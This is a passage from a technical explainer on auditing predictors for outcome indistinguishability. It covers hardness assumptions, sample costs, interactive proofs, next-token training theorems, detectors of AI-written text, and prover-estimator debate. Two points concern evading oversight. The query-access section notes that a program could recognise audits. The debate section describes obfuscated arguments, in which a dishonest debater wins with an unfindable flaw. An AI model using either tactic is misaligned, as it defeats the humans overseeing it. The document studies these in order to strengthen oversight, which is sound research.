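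The same paper refutes the Zero-Weight k-Clique hypotheses, which held that finding a k-clique whose edge weights add up to 0 takes essentially nᵏ steps. The equivalent claim for ordinary cliques has been known to be false since 1985, because an algorithm based on matrix multiplication counts them faster.

An ordinary clique problem is a weighted one in which every weight is 0, so the new algorithm also works for ordinary cliques, but it offers no improvement there. For triangles, it takes n^2.9983 steps, while matrix multiplication takes about n^2.25.

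The 3SUM result removes one minor piece of support. Dwork and colleagues cite a 2014 proof that the k-SUM conjecture, which extends the 3SUM hypothesis to sums of k numbers, would imply a lower bound for finding k-cliques. The 3SUM hypothesis is the k = 3 case of that conjecture, so the 3SUM result refutes the conjecture for k = 3. The APSP result has no direct effect on clique counting.

Several papers from November 2026 also refute hypotheses about hypercliques, which are cliques in structures whose edges join three or more vertices. These are also different problems, and the exponent in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* is still proportional to k.

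### How much support the clique assumption has left

The strongest proposed replacement for ETH for cliques is the k × k Clique Hypothesis, which Stefan Szeider proposed after the refutation. The problem is to decide whether a graph whose vertices form a k × k grid has a clique with one vertex from each row. Trying every choice takes about kᵏ = 2^(k log k) steps, and the hypothesis is that no algorithm takes only 2^o(k log k). Molter reports that the hypothesis would again rule out finding k-cliques in n^o(k) steps. According to Brunner and colleagues, the algorithm of Vassilevska Williams and Zamir doesn't threaten the hypothesis, because it improves only a constant in the exponent on these grids.

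The k × k Clique Hypothesis covers only deterministic algorithms, but the theorem requires clique counting to be hard for randomised ones. Basing the theorem on the hypothesis therefore requires assuming a randomised version of it.

Brunner and colleagues instead recommend returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis from 1990. It is weaker than ETH and consistent with the new algorithms, and they show that it still implies many of the lower bounds based on ETH, with slightly smaller exponents. But it can't replace the k × k Clique Hypothesis, because it doesn't rule out solving the grid problem in 2ᵏ steps.

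A more established assumption, FPT ≠ W[1], is that no algorithm finds k-cliques in F(k) × nᶜ steps for any computable function F and any constant c that doesn't depend on k. Researchers have used it for decades to argue that many other problems are hard, much as they have used P ≠ NP. If extended to randomised algorithms and to a separate algorithm for each k, it would support the claim that the predictor's exponent has to keep growing, but it wouldn't show that the exponent grows in proportion to k.

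The evidence for proportional growth is mainly that nobody has found a better algorithm. The same kind of evidence supported the 3SUM, APSP and ETH hypotheses, all of which were recently shown to be false. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) contains notes that Bill Gasarch, who writes Computational Complexity with Fortnow, made about two years earlier. He gave the many failed attempts as a reason to believe the three hypotheses, and regretted the lack of a theorem that would support them more firmly.

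Clique counting may also be vulnerable to the same methods. Jabal Ameli and colleagues trace both the refutations of ETH and the faster clique algorithm to similar ways of breaking up the function that checks whether two strings are equal. *The 3-Uniform Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) concludes that fairly simple combinations of algebraic techniques can achieve more than people had thought. The clique theorem is still valid, but its assumption deserves less confidence than it did in 2020.

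### Why BPP and PSPACE are unaffected

None of these algorithms brings BPP and PSPACE noticeably closer together. 3SUM, APSP, matrix multiplication and clique counting for a fixed k already had polynomial-time algorithms, so lowering their exponents doesn't move any problem into polynomial time.

The 3-SAT algorithm does solve a problem with no known polynomial-time solution, but its running time is far from polynomial. Fortnow points out that it doesn't even give subexponential algorithms for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. For example, it doesn't improve on known algorithms for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. If BPP equalled PSPACE, every problem in NP would have a randomised polynomial-time algorithm, and so would many problems that seem even harder.

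## The cost of checking that a predictor is indistinguishable

The lower bounds in the previous section apply to building a predictor. A hospital that buys a finished predictor has to audit it, which means searching a class of distinguishers for one with an advantage above ε. An audit needs records of real outcomes, computing time and access to the predictor, and having more of one doesn't always make up for having too little of another.

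### Samples

An auditor with the predictions can easily generate as many simulated outcomes as it likes. Real outcomes are scarcer; a record of five-year survival, for example, takes five years to produce. The number of real records the auditor needs depends on how precisely it must measure a distinguisher's acceptance rate on real pairs.

Suppose a distinguisher accepts a share q of all real pairs, and the auditor measures a share q̂ among n randomly chosen records. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a measured average strays from the true one, gives

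Pr[|q̂ − q| > ε] ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

The right-hand side falls to 5% when n = ln(40)/(2ε²), which is about 18,000 records for an ε of 0.01.

For a whole class C, every estimate has to be accurate at once. The chance that at least one is too far off is at most the sum of the individual chances, |C| × 2e^(−2nε²). Keeping this sum below δ takes

n = ln(2|C|/δ) / (2ε²)

records. Dwork and colleagues obtain the same order, log|C|/ε², for one round of their construction.

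The class can be huge because the number of records needed grows only with the logarithm of |C|. If each distinguisher can be described in b bits, the class has at most 2ᵇ members, and each extra bit adds only about 3,500 records at an ε of 0.01. The table assumes 95% confidence and a machine that applies a distinguisher to a billion records a second.

| Class of distinguishers | Records needed | Time to try them all |
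|---|---|---|
| One fixed distinguisher | 18,000 | under a millisecond |
| Groups defined by four of 100 yes-or-no attributes | 108,000 | 2 hours |
| All 40-bit descriptions | 157,000 | 5.5 years |
| All 60-bit descriptions | 226,000 | 8 million years |
| All million-bit descriptions | 3.5 billion | a number of years with about 301,000 digits |

A distinguisher of 1,000 operations, the size in some earlier examples, takes about 26,000 bits to describe, because each operation needs 4 bits for its type and 11 for each of its two inputs. Auditing against all distinguishers of this size takes about 90 million records.

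These numbers hold only if the trainer hasn't seen the records, since a predictor that has memorised their outcomes will look perfect on them. The same problem arises if the trainer repairs a predictor that failed and the auditor retests it on the same records, because the repair depends on them. The simplest solution is to draw new records for every round. Dwork and colleagues calculate that this raises the total number of records needed to build a predictor to order log|C|/ε⁴.

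Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduce the amount of data needed by using techniques from differential privacy, which make the repairs reveal little about any single record. For multicalibration with an error of 0.1 and groups that are each at least 5% of the population, their method lowers the factor that multiplies log|C| from about 6 × 10¹³ to about 3 × 10⁷, ignoring constants.

### Auditing as a learning problem

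An auditor can try every distinguisher when groups are defined by four attributes, but not when the class of distinguishers is rich. The auditor then has to search more directly for one that succeeds, which is a learning problem.

As before, let d(x) be 1 where a distinguisher accepts only outcome 1, −1 where it accepts only outcome 0, and 0 elsewhere. The advantage was E[d(x)(p*(x) − p(x))]. On average the real outcome y* equals the true probability p*(x), so

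advantage = E[d(x)(y* − p(x))].

The auditor can compute the prediction's error, y* − p(x), for every record, so an audit is a search for a function d in the class that correlates with the errors. This is weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that does noticeably better than random guessing whenever the class contains a good one, even if no rule in the class fits the data perfectly.

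The equivalence also holds in the other direction. Suppose someone has files with yes-or-no labels and wants a rule that predicts them. They can treat the labels as outcomes and audit the predictor that always gives 1/2. Each rule becomes a distinguisher that accepts when the outcome agrees with the rule. If a rule is right 60% of the time, its distinguisher accepts 60% of the real pairs and half of the simulated ones, so its advantage is 0.1. Anyone who can find a successful distinguisher has therefore learned a useful rule, so auditing even this constant predictor is as hard as learning the class of rules.

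Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, proved a similar equivalence for fairness conditions, such as requiring a program to accept people from every group at the same rate. In their example of why an auditor has to consider so many groups, a program accepts only black men and white women, in a population where race and sex are independent and each divides people in half. The program accepts half of each sex and half of each race, but no black women. With 20 such attributes, there are more than a million combinations.

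Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that learning a predictor that is multicalibrated for a collection of groups is as hard as weak agnostic learning for that collection, which matches the result for auditing. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) extends the equivalence between auditing and agnostic learning to predictors of outcomes with more than two possible values, losing only a constant factor in the error.

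### Which classes are hard to audit

For some classes of distinguishers built from cryptography, a few records contain all the information an auditor needs, but nobody can extract it. A pseudorandom function has a short secret key, and its values look like coin tosses to anyone without that key. Suppose the outcomes are the values of such a function with a 128-bit key. The class has one distinguisher for each possible key, which accepts a record when the outcome equals the function's value under that key.

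The constant predictor 1/2 fails badly here, because the distinguisher with the right key has an advantage of 1/2. About 200 records are enough to identify that key, since any given wrong key would match them all with a probability of about 2⁻²⁰⁰. But an efficient auditor can't detect the failure, because trying every key at a billion a second would take about 10²² years, and a much faster method would break the function.

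Pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions do, so this example assumes only that one-way functions exist, the most basic assumption in cryptography. From assumptions of this kind, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude that learning a multicalibrated predictor takes at least on the order of |C|ᵗ time in the worst case, for some constant t > 0. So no general method can have a running time that grows only with log|C|, as the number of records needed does.

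Auditing can also be hard for much simpler classes. Kearns and colleagues show that under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time method can always audit for groups defined by a conjunction, such as "over 65 and diabetic and a smoker", or by a linear threshold, such as a weighted sum of risk factors above some cutoff. The assumption behind such results depends on what the auditor may return. Guruswami and Raghavendra proved in 2006 that finding a threshold rule slightly better than a coin toss is NP-hard, even if some threshold rule is right 99% of the time. Their proof covers only methods that return a threshold rule. Stefan Tiegel showed in 2023 that the problem remains hard when the auditor may return any efficient distinguisher, assuming that certain lattice problems are hard.

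### The cryptographic results of late 2026

Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A typical hard problem is to find a short step from one grid point to another, given only long steps. Such problems seem hard even for quantum computers, so many newer encryption systems rely on them.

In November 2026, Anthropic shared results on lattices, including a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems much faster than experts had expected. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the algorithm works on structured lattices, which have special algebraic properties that make encryption more efficient. Tiegel's result, like earlier work that uses lattice problems to show that learning is hard, relies on generic lattices, which lack these properties.

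The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on generic lattices and no better classical attack on the mainstream systems of either kind. Other results in the collection strengthen the theoretical case for cryptography based on generic lattices. The assumption behind Tiegel's result is therefore better supported than before.

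Even for structured lattices, the new algorithm is not a practical attack. Its running time is n^O(log n) for a lattice built from a fixed number of components of size n. CIRG estimates that attacking the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. This is much larger than the 2⁶⁴ that n^(log n) gives for n = 256, the value used in the main encryption standard, because the formula leaves out large factors. CIRG also mentions separate classical attacks on structured lattices that use the refutation of ETH and run only slightly faster than exponential time.

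The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December are harder to assess, because the companies have not disclosed which systems are affected. They say only that the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and that the post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics. This suggests that the weaknesses affect older public-key systems, some of which depend on the difficulty of factoring. In 1989, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant used factoring and related problems to show that several classes of simple formulas and circuits are hard to learn. If the weaknesses turn out to concern factoring, those proofs will no longer establish that learning is hard. The pseudorandom function example will still hold, because any one-way function is enough for it.

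### Auditing with heuristics

These hardness results concern the worst case, and machine-learning methods often succeed on problems that are intractable in theory. The equivalence in Kearns and colleagues' paper holds for each distribution separately, so a heuristic that learns well on a particular dataset can also audit on it. They tried this on a dataset about communities and crime, using ordinary regression to search groups defined by linear thresholds on 18 protected attributes. They found violations that checking each attribute separately would have missed, and used the regression to help train classifiers that reduced them.

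If a heuristic finds a distinguisher, the auditor can confirm its advantage with 18,000 new records, regardless of how the heuristic found it. If it finds nothing, the auditor can't tell whether the predictor passes or the heuristic isn't good enough. The heuristic therefore gives good evidence only when it finds a distinguisher, but the user of a safety case wants to establish that no successful distinguisher exists.

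### When checking is harder than learning

Auditing can be hard even when the class of groups is easy to learn. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives the auditor a subroutine that takes weighted records and finds the group in the class that fits them best. The predictor outputs m different values, and a group's total error is the sum of the sizes of its errors at those values.

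Within one group, predictions of 0.3 may be too low while predictions of 0.4 are too high. So to find the worst group, the auditor has to choose for each predicted value whether to look for predictions that are too high or too low. One call to the subroutine finds the worst group for a given combination of choices, but with m possible values there are 2ᵐ combinations. If the predictions are whole percentages, m is 101 and there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ combinations.

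To prove that there is no general shortcut, Okoroafor encodes the well-known NP-hard problem of dividing a network's points into two halves with as many links between them as possible. Each predicted value represents a point, and choosing "too high" or "too low" for that value puts the point in one half or the other. Unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm, no polynomial-time method can always estimate the error even to within some fixed percentage. This holds even for classes where the subroutine is very fast. However, fewer than 4m calls to the subroutine, about 400 in this example, are enough for a rough estimate, to within a factor of √m, or about 10.

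For the same classes, the subroutine is enough to train a multicalibrated predictor efficiently, because the learner chooses its own predictions to keep the errors small and never has to measure the error of someone else's predictor. But learning this way needs more data. Let D be the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its groups can divide in every possible way. Learning with the subroutine takes on the order of D/ε³ records, while on the order of (D + m)/ε² records contain enough information to check a finished predictor. With D = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, learning takes 10 billion records and checking takes 100 million. A regulator with enough data might therefore find it easier to train a predictor than to certify one submitted by a company.

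Another option is swap multicalibration, a stricter condition that adds up the worst errors at each value, allowing a different group for each one. It is easier to check because the auditor can deal with the values separately, using only 2m calls. The drawback is again the amount of data. On the order of mD/ε² records are enough, which is about 10 billion in this example.

### The case for query access

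Dwork and colleagues describe their lower bound as the first scientific grounds for giving auditors query access. Suppose auditors have a fixed amount of computation. In the 12-clique example, a predictor may need 32 years per prediction to satisfy auditors who can query it, while one that takes 24 minutes can satisfy auditors who can't. A company that shows auditors only its past predictions could therefore pass with a much worse predictor.

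This argument depends on the clique assumption or on BPP and PSPACE being different, but queries also have a simpler advantage that needs no such assumption. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a program gives identical twins the same prediction, in a population of half a million pairs. An auditor who receives random patient files with their predictions will need about 1,400 of them before expecting to see both members of one pair. An auditor with query access can choose a pair and run the program on both twins. If the program gives the twins different predictions in 10% of pairs, checking 29 random pairs will reveal this with 95% probability.

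Dwork and Tankala describe the limits of sample-only checks more generally, for efficient tests that see a yes-or-no function's values on a small number of random inputs. Up to small changes in the function, such a test can check only properties that depend on the function's averages over some efficiently recognisable division of the inputs. These properties include overall rates and rates within groups, but not whether twins are treated alike.

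Query access still has limits:

- A query returns a prediction, not an outcome. Running the program on an invented patient doesn't show whether that patient would survive.
- The trainer may connect the auditor to a different program from the one in use, or write a program that recognises audits.
- The auditor may not have all the inputs. In the model that Kearns and colleagues use, the auditor sees only protected attributes such as race and sex, and may not know that the program also uses purchased consumer data.

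The advantage from the clique argument also disappears once auditors can run distinguishers that contain copies of the predictor, though they still have to find a distinguisher that works.

### Proofs from an untrusted trainer

It is easy to prove that a predictor fails. Anyone who finds a successful distinguisher can submit it, and a regulator could offer rewards for doing so. If 1,000 people each submit a distinguisher before the regulator opens a fresh set of records, 53,000 records are enough to test all 1,000 distinguishers at an ε of 0.01. Proving that a predictor passes is harder, because the proof must cover every distinguisher in the class.

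An interactive proof might help. A powerful but untrusted prover, here the trainer, answers a series of challenges from a weaker verifier. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, while a dishonest one has only a small chance of getting a false claim accepted. UK AISI lists such protocols among its research problems, as a way for a limited but trusted system to get reliable help from a more capable one.

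For a fixed set of records, a trainer can in principle prove to an auditor, through an interactive proof, that a predictor passes. A computer can try every distinguisher in turn while reusing the same memory, so the search takes exponential time but only polynomial memory. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that an efficient verifier can check the answer to any problem solvable with polynomial memory if a prover helps. But the trainer, acting as the prover, may need exponential time, which is infeasible. If an efficient prover could succeed using only the predictor and the records, the auditor could run both sides of the proof and audit efficiently alone. For classes that are hard to audit, the trainer therefore needs something the auditor lacks, such as more data or a record of the training.

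In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021), Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff studied how a prover with more data can help a verifier find a rule nearly as accurate as the best one in a class. This is closely related to an audit, because no distinguisher in the class succeeds if even the best rule for predicting the direction of a predictor's errors hardly beats a coin toss. They found one class, built from thresholds, for which learning takes order D samples but verification takes only order √D, a difference of a factor of about 1,000 when D is a million.

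For another class, functions that combine a small number of parities, their prover queries the labels of inputs it chooses, while the verifier needs only random samples. This could work when the reference is a system that can be queried, but not when the labels are real-world outcomes, because an invented patient has no outcome to observe. They also constructed a class for which verification takes nearly as many samples as learning. In 2023, Mutreja and Shafer proved that verification always needs at least order √D/ε² samples, so a prover can't reduce the verifier's data to almost nothing.

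For the classes that Okoroafor shows are easier to learn than to check, the trainer could prove that it ran the learning algorithm correctly. The predictor's quality would then follow from the theorem about that algorithm. Joe Kilian showed in 1992 how to construct such proofs so that checking them is much faster than repeating the computation. The proofs require hash functions for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output. The verifier would also have to supply the training data and the random choices, because the trainer could otherwise pick ones that give a bad predictor. This method reduces the verifier's computation but not the data it needs, and it doesn't work for a predictor trained in some other way.

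Herman and Rothblum give a more general protocol in *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (2025). It covers any property that a computer could check efficiently given a complete table of the distribution, and it also relies on hash functions. The number of samples the verifier needs is about the square root of the number of entries in the table. For files with 100 yes-or-no attributes, the table has about 10³⁰ entries, so the verifier would need about 10¹⁵ samples.

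*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, a 2024 paper by Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum, proposes proving that each answer is correct instead of proving that the whole predictor is. They trained a small language model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and to prove that its answer is right. For 84 and 60, the answer is 12, and the proof is that 12 divides both numbers and that 3 × 60 − 2 × 84 = 12. The equation means that any number that divides both 84 and 60 also divides 12, so no common divisor is larger. When the training examples included the intermediate steps, the share of answers the model could prove rose from about 60% to over 95%.

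The verifier rejects any wrong answer with high probability, however rare the input and however the model was trained, which an audit can't guarantee. But the model sometimes can't prove a correct answer. The method also works only for questions whose answers can be proved correct and whose proofs we know how to check, so it can't be used for a prediction that a patient has a 70% chance of surviving five years.

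For tasks where nobody has written a verifier, Hammond and Adam-Day's *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2025) trains a neural network to be one. Their experiments include language models that check whether code is correct. But a trained verifier has learned to resist only the provers used in training, so the guarantee against every possible prover no longer holds. UK AISI's open questions include which problems allow provable guarantees and how closely those problems resemble real uses of AI.

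## Whether next-token training produces indistinguishable language models

An audit is unnecessary if a theorem guarantees that the training method produces predictors that pass. Cao and Vempala prove such a theorem for the first stage of training a language model. The model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model to lower its loss, which is the average of −ln q over the training text, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of about 0.69.

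The model writes by drawing a token from its predicted probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Predicting single tokens well doesn't obviously make longer passages realistic. For example, a model that predicts from only the previous two tokens can write an ungrammatical sentence in which any three consecutive tokens fit together.

### Next-k-token distinguishers

A next-k-token distinguisher receives the beginning of a real document, called the prefix, and the k tokens that follow it. Those tokens come either from the document itself or from the model, which has continued the same prefix. In the earlier terms, the prefix is the input, the k tokens are the outcome, and the distinguisher has no access to the model. Its advantage is an average over all n positions in a document where the continuation could start:

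advantage of d = (1/n) Σᵢ (Pr[d accepts the model's k tokens at i] − Pr[d accepts the real k tokens at i]).

A larger k makes the test harder to pass. If a model makes an unnatural choice once in 1,000 tokens, 1% of its 10-token continuations contain one, but 63% of its 1,000-token continuations do. Averaging over positions makes the test easier, because complete failures at a few positions barely affect the advantage.

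### The theorem

The theorem concerns recurrent neural networks, which read tokens one at a time and carry information forward in a set of nodes. Suppose the distinguishers are recurrent networks with at most ℓ nodes and a limited running time. Minimising the next-token loss over larger recurrent networks then produces a model against which none of these distinguishers has an advantage above ε. For a fixed vocabulary, the number of nodes in the model is at most of order

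k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴.

This bound doesn't depend on document length or on how complicated the training text is. Halving ε multiplies the bound by 16. Cao and Vempala also prove a version that limits how many bits each node stores, so the small number of nodes doesn't depend on storing enormous numbers in them.

The training procedure finds the best model of one size, then the best model of a slightly larger size. If the larger model's loss is lower by less than ε²/(4k), the procedure returns the smaller model. Otherwise it moves up a size and tries again. If the starting size is chosen at random from a suitable range, two sizes are enough with probability at least 90%.

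The constants are large. With k = 10, ε = 0.1, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and distinguishers of 1,000 nodes, the starting size is between 36 trillion and 4.4 quadrillion nodes, which is at least about 36 billion times the size of the distinguishers. The running time is far worse, because training has to cover networks whose number of steps per token has at least 2.4 million digits.

### How a distinguisher lowers the loss

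Suppose a distinguisher accepts continuations that contain a mistake in arithmetic. If it accepts 30% of the model's continuations but only 10% of the real ones, its advantage α is 0.2. We can improve the model by multiplying the probability of every accepted continuation by e^(−0.2), or about 0.82, then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1. The share of the model's continuations with mistakes falls from 30% to about 26%.

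In general, let a be the acceptance rate on the model's continuations and b the rate on real ones, so that α = a − b. The reweighting lowers the log probability of each accepted continuation by α. The rescaling raises every log probability by −ln Z, where Z = 1 − a(1 − e^(−α)). On average, the log probability of the real continuation therefore rises by

−ln Z − αb ≥ a(α − α²/2) − αb = α² − aα²/2 ≥ α²/2.

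This is the gain for one block of k tokens. To cover a whole document, Cao and Vempala divide it into non-overlapping blocks, choose the best of the k possible starting points for the first block, and prove that the loss per token falls by at least α²/(4k).

Suppose training has found the best model of some size, but a distinguisher still has an advantage above ε. The reweighted model, which contains the distinguisher, fits within the next size up, and its loss is lower by more than ε²/(4k). So if the best model of the next size doesn't lower the loss by that much, no such distinguisher exists.

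A model that gives all V tokens in the vocabulary equal probability has a loss of ln V, and no loss is below 0. Drops of more than ε²/(4k) can therefore happen at no more than 4k ln V/ε² sizes, or about 46,000 in the example. The procedure picks its starting size from ten times that many sizes. This argument resembles the audit-and-update argument, but it uses the loss instead of the squared distance D and doesn't require a search for the distinguisher.

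### Transformers and gradient descent

The reweighting applies to whole blocks of k tokens, but a language model gives probabilities for one token at a time. To get these, the new model adds up the probabilities of every possible continuation of the block. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and k = 10, there are 10⁵⁰ possible blocks. In the theorem, a recurrent network can pause between tokens, save its state and go through all the blocks, and each further improvement repeats this search on top of the previous one.

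Most current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers and so can't do enough computation per token for such a search. The reweighting and the argument about minimising the loss work for any kind of model, but extending the theorem to transformers would require a proof that a slightly larger transformer can compute the reweighted probabilities.

Next-token training probably can't produce an indistinguishable model for some texts. One example is a set of documents that each give a large number followed by its prime factors. The writer can choose the primes first and multiply them, and a small distinguisher can check the result, but a model that continues from the number has to factor it. Cao and Vempala expect very long running times to be unavoidable in such cases, though shortcuts may exist for text with more convenient structure.

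Developers train models by gradient descent, which changes the model's weights in small steps and may not reach the lowest possible loss. Suppose the trained model's loss is δ above that of the best model of the next size. The reweighting argument then gives

α ≤ 2√(kδ).

If δ is 0.01, a distinguisher could have an advantage of up to 0.63 at k = 10, and the bound is useless from k = 25 onwards.

A different bound also applies to transformers, and it covers distinguishers of any size. If the model's per-token loss is κ above the loss of the true distribution of the training text, no distinguisher's advantage over k tokens exceeds √(kκ/2). To guarantee an advantage of at most 0.1 over 500 tokens, this bound requires κ to be at most 0.00004. Nobody knows the true distribution's loss, so developers can't tell from the training loss alone whether κ is this small.

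*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that even exact minimisation of next-token loss can pick a poor model when no model in the class matches the true distribution of text. A model's error here is the squared distance between its distribution over whole texts of H tokens and the true one. In the paper's examples, the class contains a good model, but the model with the lowest next-token loss has an error about H times as large, up to the maximum possible. A slow method avoids this growth with H, but under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can avoid it completely for one simple family of models.

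The two results are compatible. Cao and Vempala's distinguishers receive only k tokens after a real prefix, and their procedure keeps enlarging the model until doing so brings little improvement. Cao and Vempala also assume that training minimises the loss over the whole distribution, and leave open how many documents this takes.

### Faithfulness to the training text

The theorem uses the training text as its reference, so it guarantees faithfulness to that text, including its errors. It does not establish whether human text is a safe reference. The guarantee is also an average over prefixes from the training text, and users' prompts may differ greatly from those prefixes. Once the model has written k tokens, it is continuing its own text rather than a real document.

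A model can imitate its training text faithfully and still give wrong answers, as a simulation in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) illustrates. The task is to decide whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, and some training examples work through the string bit by bit, with random mistakes. If each step is wrong 10% of the time, a model that faithfully imitates 20 steps gets the right answer only about 51% of the time. At this noise level, the model's answers after next-token training seemed uncorrelated with the right ones. Reinforcement learning could then produce a model that solved the task. A distinguisher that checks the answer could easily tell this model's output from the training text.

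### How well classifiers separate model text from human text

In several recent experiments, researchers trained classifiers to recognise text from language models. If humans wrote half of the texts, a classifier with accuracy c has an advantage of 2c − 1, so 95% accuracy is an advantage of 0.9.

In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026), classifiers recognised text from Llama 3.3 70B, a model trained to follow instructions. When the prompts contained no examples, accuracy was at least 98% for abstracts, news and reviews, and 89% for answers to questions. With other kinds of prompt, it ranged from 79% to 100%. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) reports accuracies of 95.0% for British texts and 97.2% for Swedish ones. The classifiers wrongly flagged 6.2% and 4.3% of human paragraphs, respectively.

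The training that turns a base model into an assistant seems to cause much of this difference. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (*Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, 2026) had two versions of Llama-3-8B continue the first sentences of 256 human passages. Two commercial detectors then estimated the probability that a human wrote each continuation.

| Version | GPTZero | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 96.7% | 98.8% |
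| Instruction-tuned model | 30.3% | 17.1% |

More next-token training on ordinary web text restored much of the human-likeness that the instruction-tuned model had lost. The theorem would suggest a change in this direction, since further training on human text should bring a model's output closer to that text.

But fooling two detectors doesn't show that a model would fool every distinguisher in a class. Xu and colleagues think that these detectors mainly recognise the effects of instruction tuning. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) found in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* that a classifier trained specifically on a base model's output can do much better. They took 2,000 human texts and had the base model Llama-3.2-3B write counterparts of up to 512 tokens. A classifier built from RoBERTa, an older language model, separated the two with 96% accuracy, an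 advantage of about 0.92, when the counterparts were sampled from the model's unmodified probabilities.

This doesn't contradict the theorem. For k = 512 and ε = 0.1, the proof requires a model more than 90 trillion times as large as the distinguishers, while Llama-3.2-3B has only about 25 times as many parameters as the classifier. The human texts also came from a benchmark, not from the model's training data, and the model started from specially written prompts. When Dubois and colleagues replaced the human test texts with news articles from another source, the accuracy of a classifier trained on many sampling settings fell to 72%. They suspect the classifier had mostly learned the peculiarities of its human training texts.

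A closer test of the theorem would use unseen documents from the base model's training distribution, start from real prefixes and leave the probabilities unmodified. It could then measure how the best classifier's advantage changes with the sizes of the model and the classifier.

In ordinary use, software usually modifies the model's probabilities, often by excluding unlikely tokens. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, measured how often human writers choose a token that such rules exclude. Keeping only the 50 likeliest tokens at each step excludes about 8% of human choices, and keeping only 10 excludes about 18%. If 8% of choices were excluded independently, 57% of human 10-token windows would contain a token that the system could not have produced at that position. A distinguisher that can compute the cut-off could therefore have an advantage of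 0.57, even if the underlying model matched human text perfectly.

Garcés Arias and colleagues also compared 5,261 human texts with about 1.86 million continuations from six open models under 59 sampling settings. Their classifiers used only each text's lexical diversity and predictability. On average, a classifier ranked a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one about 97% of the time. The size of these distinguishers includes the 2.7-billion-parameter language model needed to measure predictability. Larger models were not significantly harder to detect in three of the four model families, but the theorem gives no reason to expect otherwise when sampling is modified.

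Training a model on the kind of text it is meant to imitate helps more. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), classifiers recognised every tweet from language models that had not been fine-tuned. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on human tweets lowered the classifiers' accuracy by nearly 30 percentage points. Human judges' accuracy also fell, from 61.2% to 53.9%, where guessing would give about 50%.

Tweets are short, however, and several from one account give a detector more evidence than one. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) reports an experiment in which a second text from the same source raised a detector's chance of ranking a machine source above a human one from 73% to 97%.

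## Debate with an estimator whose errors the prover cannot detect

A language model that matches its training text also repeats the errors in that text. Avoiding those errors would require a reference with correct answers, which nobody has for the hardest questions. Debate is a proposal for training AI systems on such questions. One system gives and defends an answer, another looks for flaws in it, and a human judge decides who wins.

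*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a version of debate in which the second system only has to give probabilities. The paper's proof relies on outcome indistinguishability and is the fullest use of the criterion in AI oversight so far.

### Obfuscated arguments

Suppose one AI system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says a function returns the wrong value. The author traces through the function, the reviewer disputes a single step that calls a library, and eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is installed. A human can check that without reading the rest of the code. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed debate in 2018, proved that this kind of narrowing down lets a limited judge settle any problem in PSPACE, assuming both debaters have unlimited computing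 power.

A dishonest debater can exploit the limits of real debaters. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. According to Geoffrey Irving in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, one winning strategy was to give a long, complicated, false argument in which neither debater could find the flaw. The honest debater could only say that something was wrong somewhere, and the dishonest one could reply that an opponent who knew of a flaw would point to it.

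This is the obfuscated arguments problem, and Barnes gave a mathematical example of it in 2020. Let x be the product of two large random primes. A fast test shows that x isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and no efficient way to find them is publicly known. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor of x. When the opponent picks a range, the debater divides it into ten again.

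Both debaters know that one of the ranges contains a factor, but neither knows which. If x has 600 digits, its smaller prime factor has up to 300 digits, so narrowing the range to a single number takes about 300 rounds. An opponent who picks ranges at random has about one chance in 10³⁰⁰ of ending up at the factor.

### The protocol

In the version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debaters are a prover and an estimator, and the estimator never has to locate a flaw. A debate goes like this:

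1. The prover says whether a claim is true, and the estimator gives the probability that it is. The judge tosses a coin with that probability, and the prover receives a small payment if the coin agrees with its answer.
2. The prover splits the claim into q subclaims. An agreed rule, such as a majority vote, determines the claim from the answers to the subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of answers, and so also for each subclaim.
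4. The prover picks one subclaim to pursue and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. It may also decline to bet.
5. The prover splits that subclaim, and the debate continues from step 3. After d splits, a human judges the last subclaim directly.

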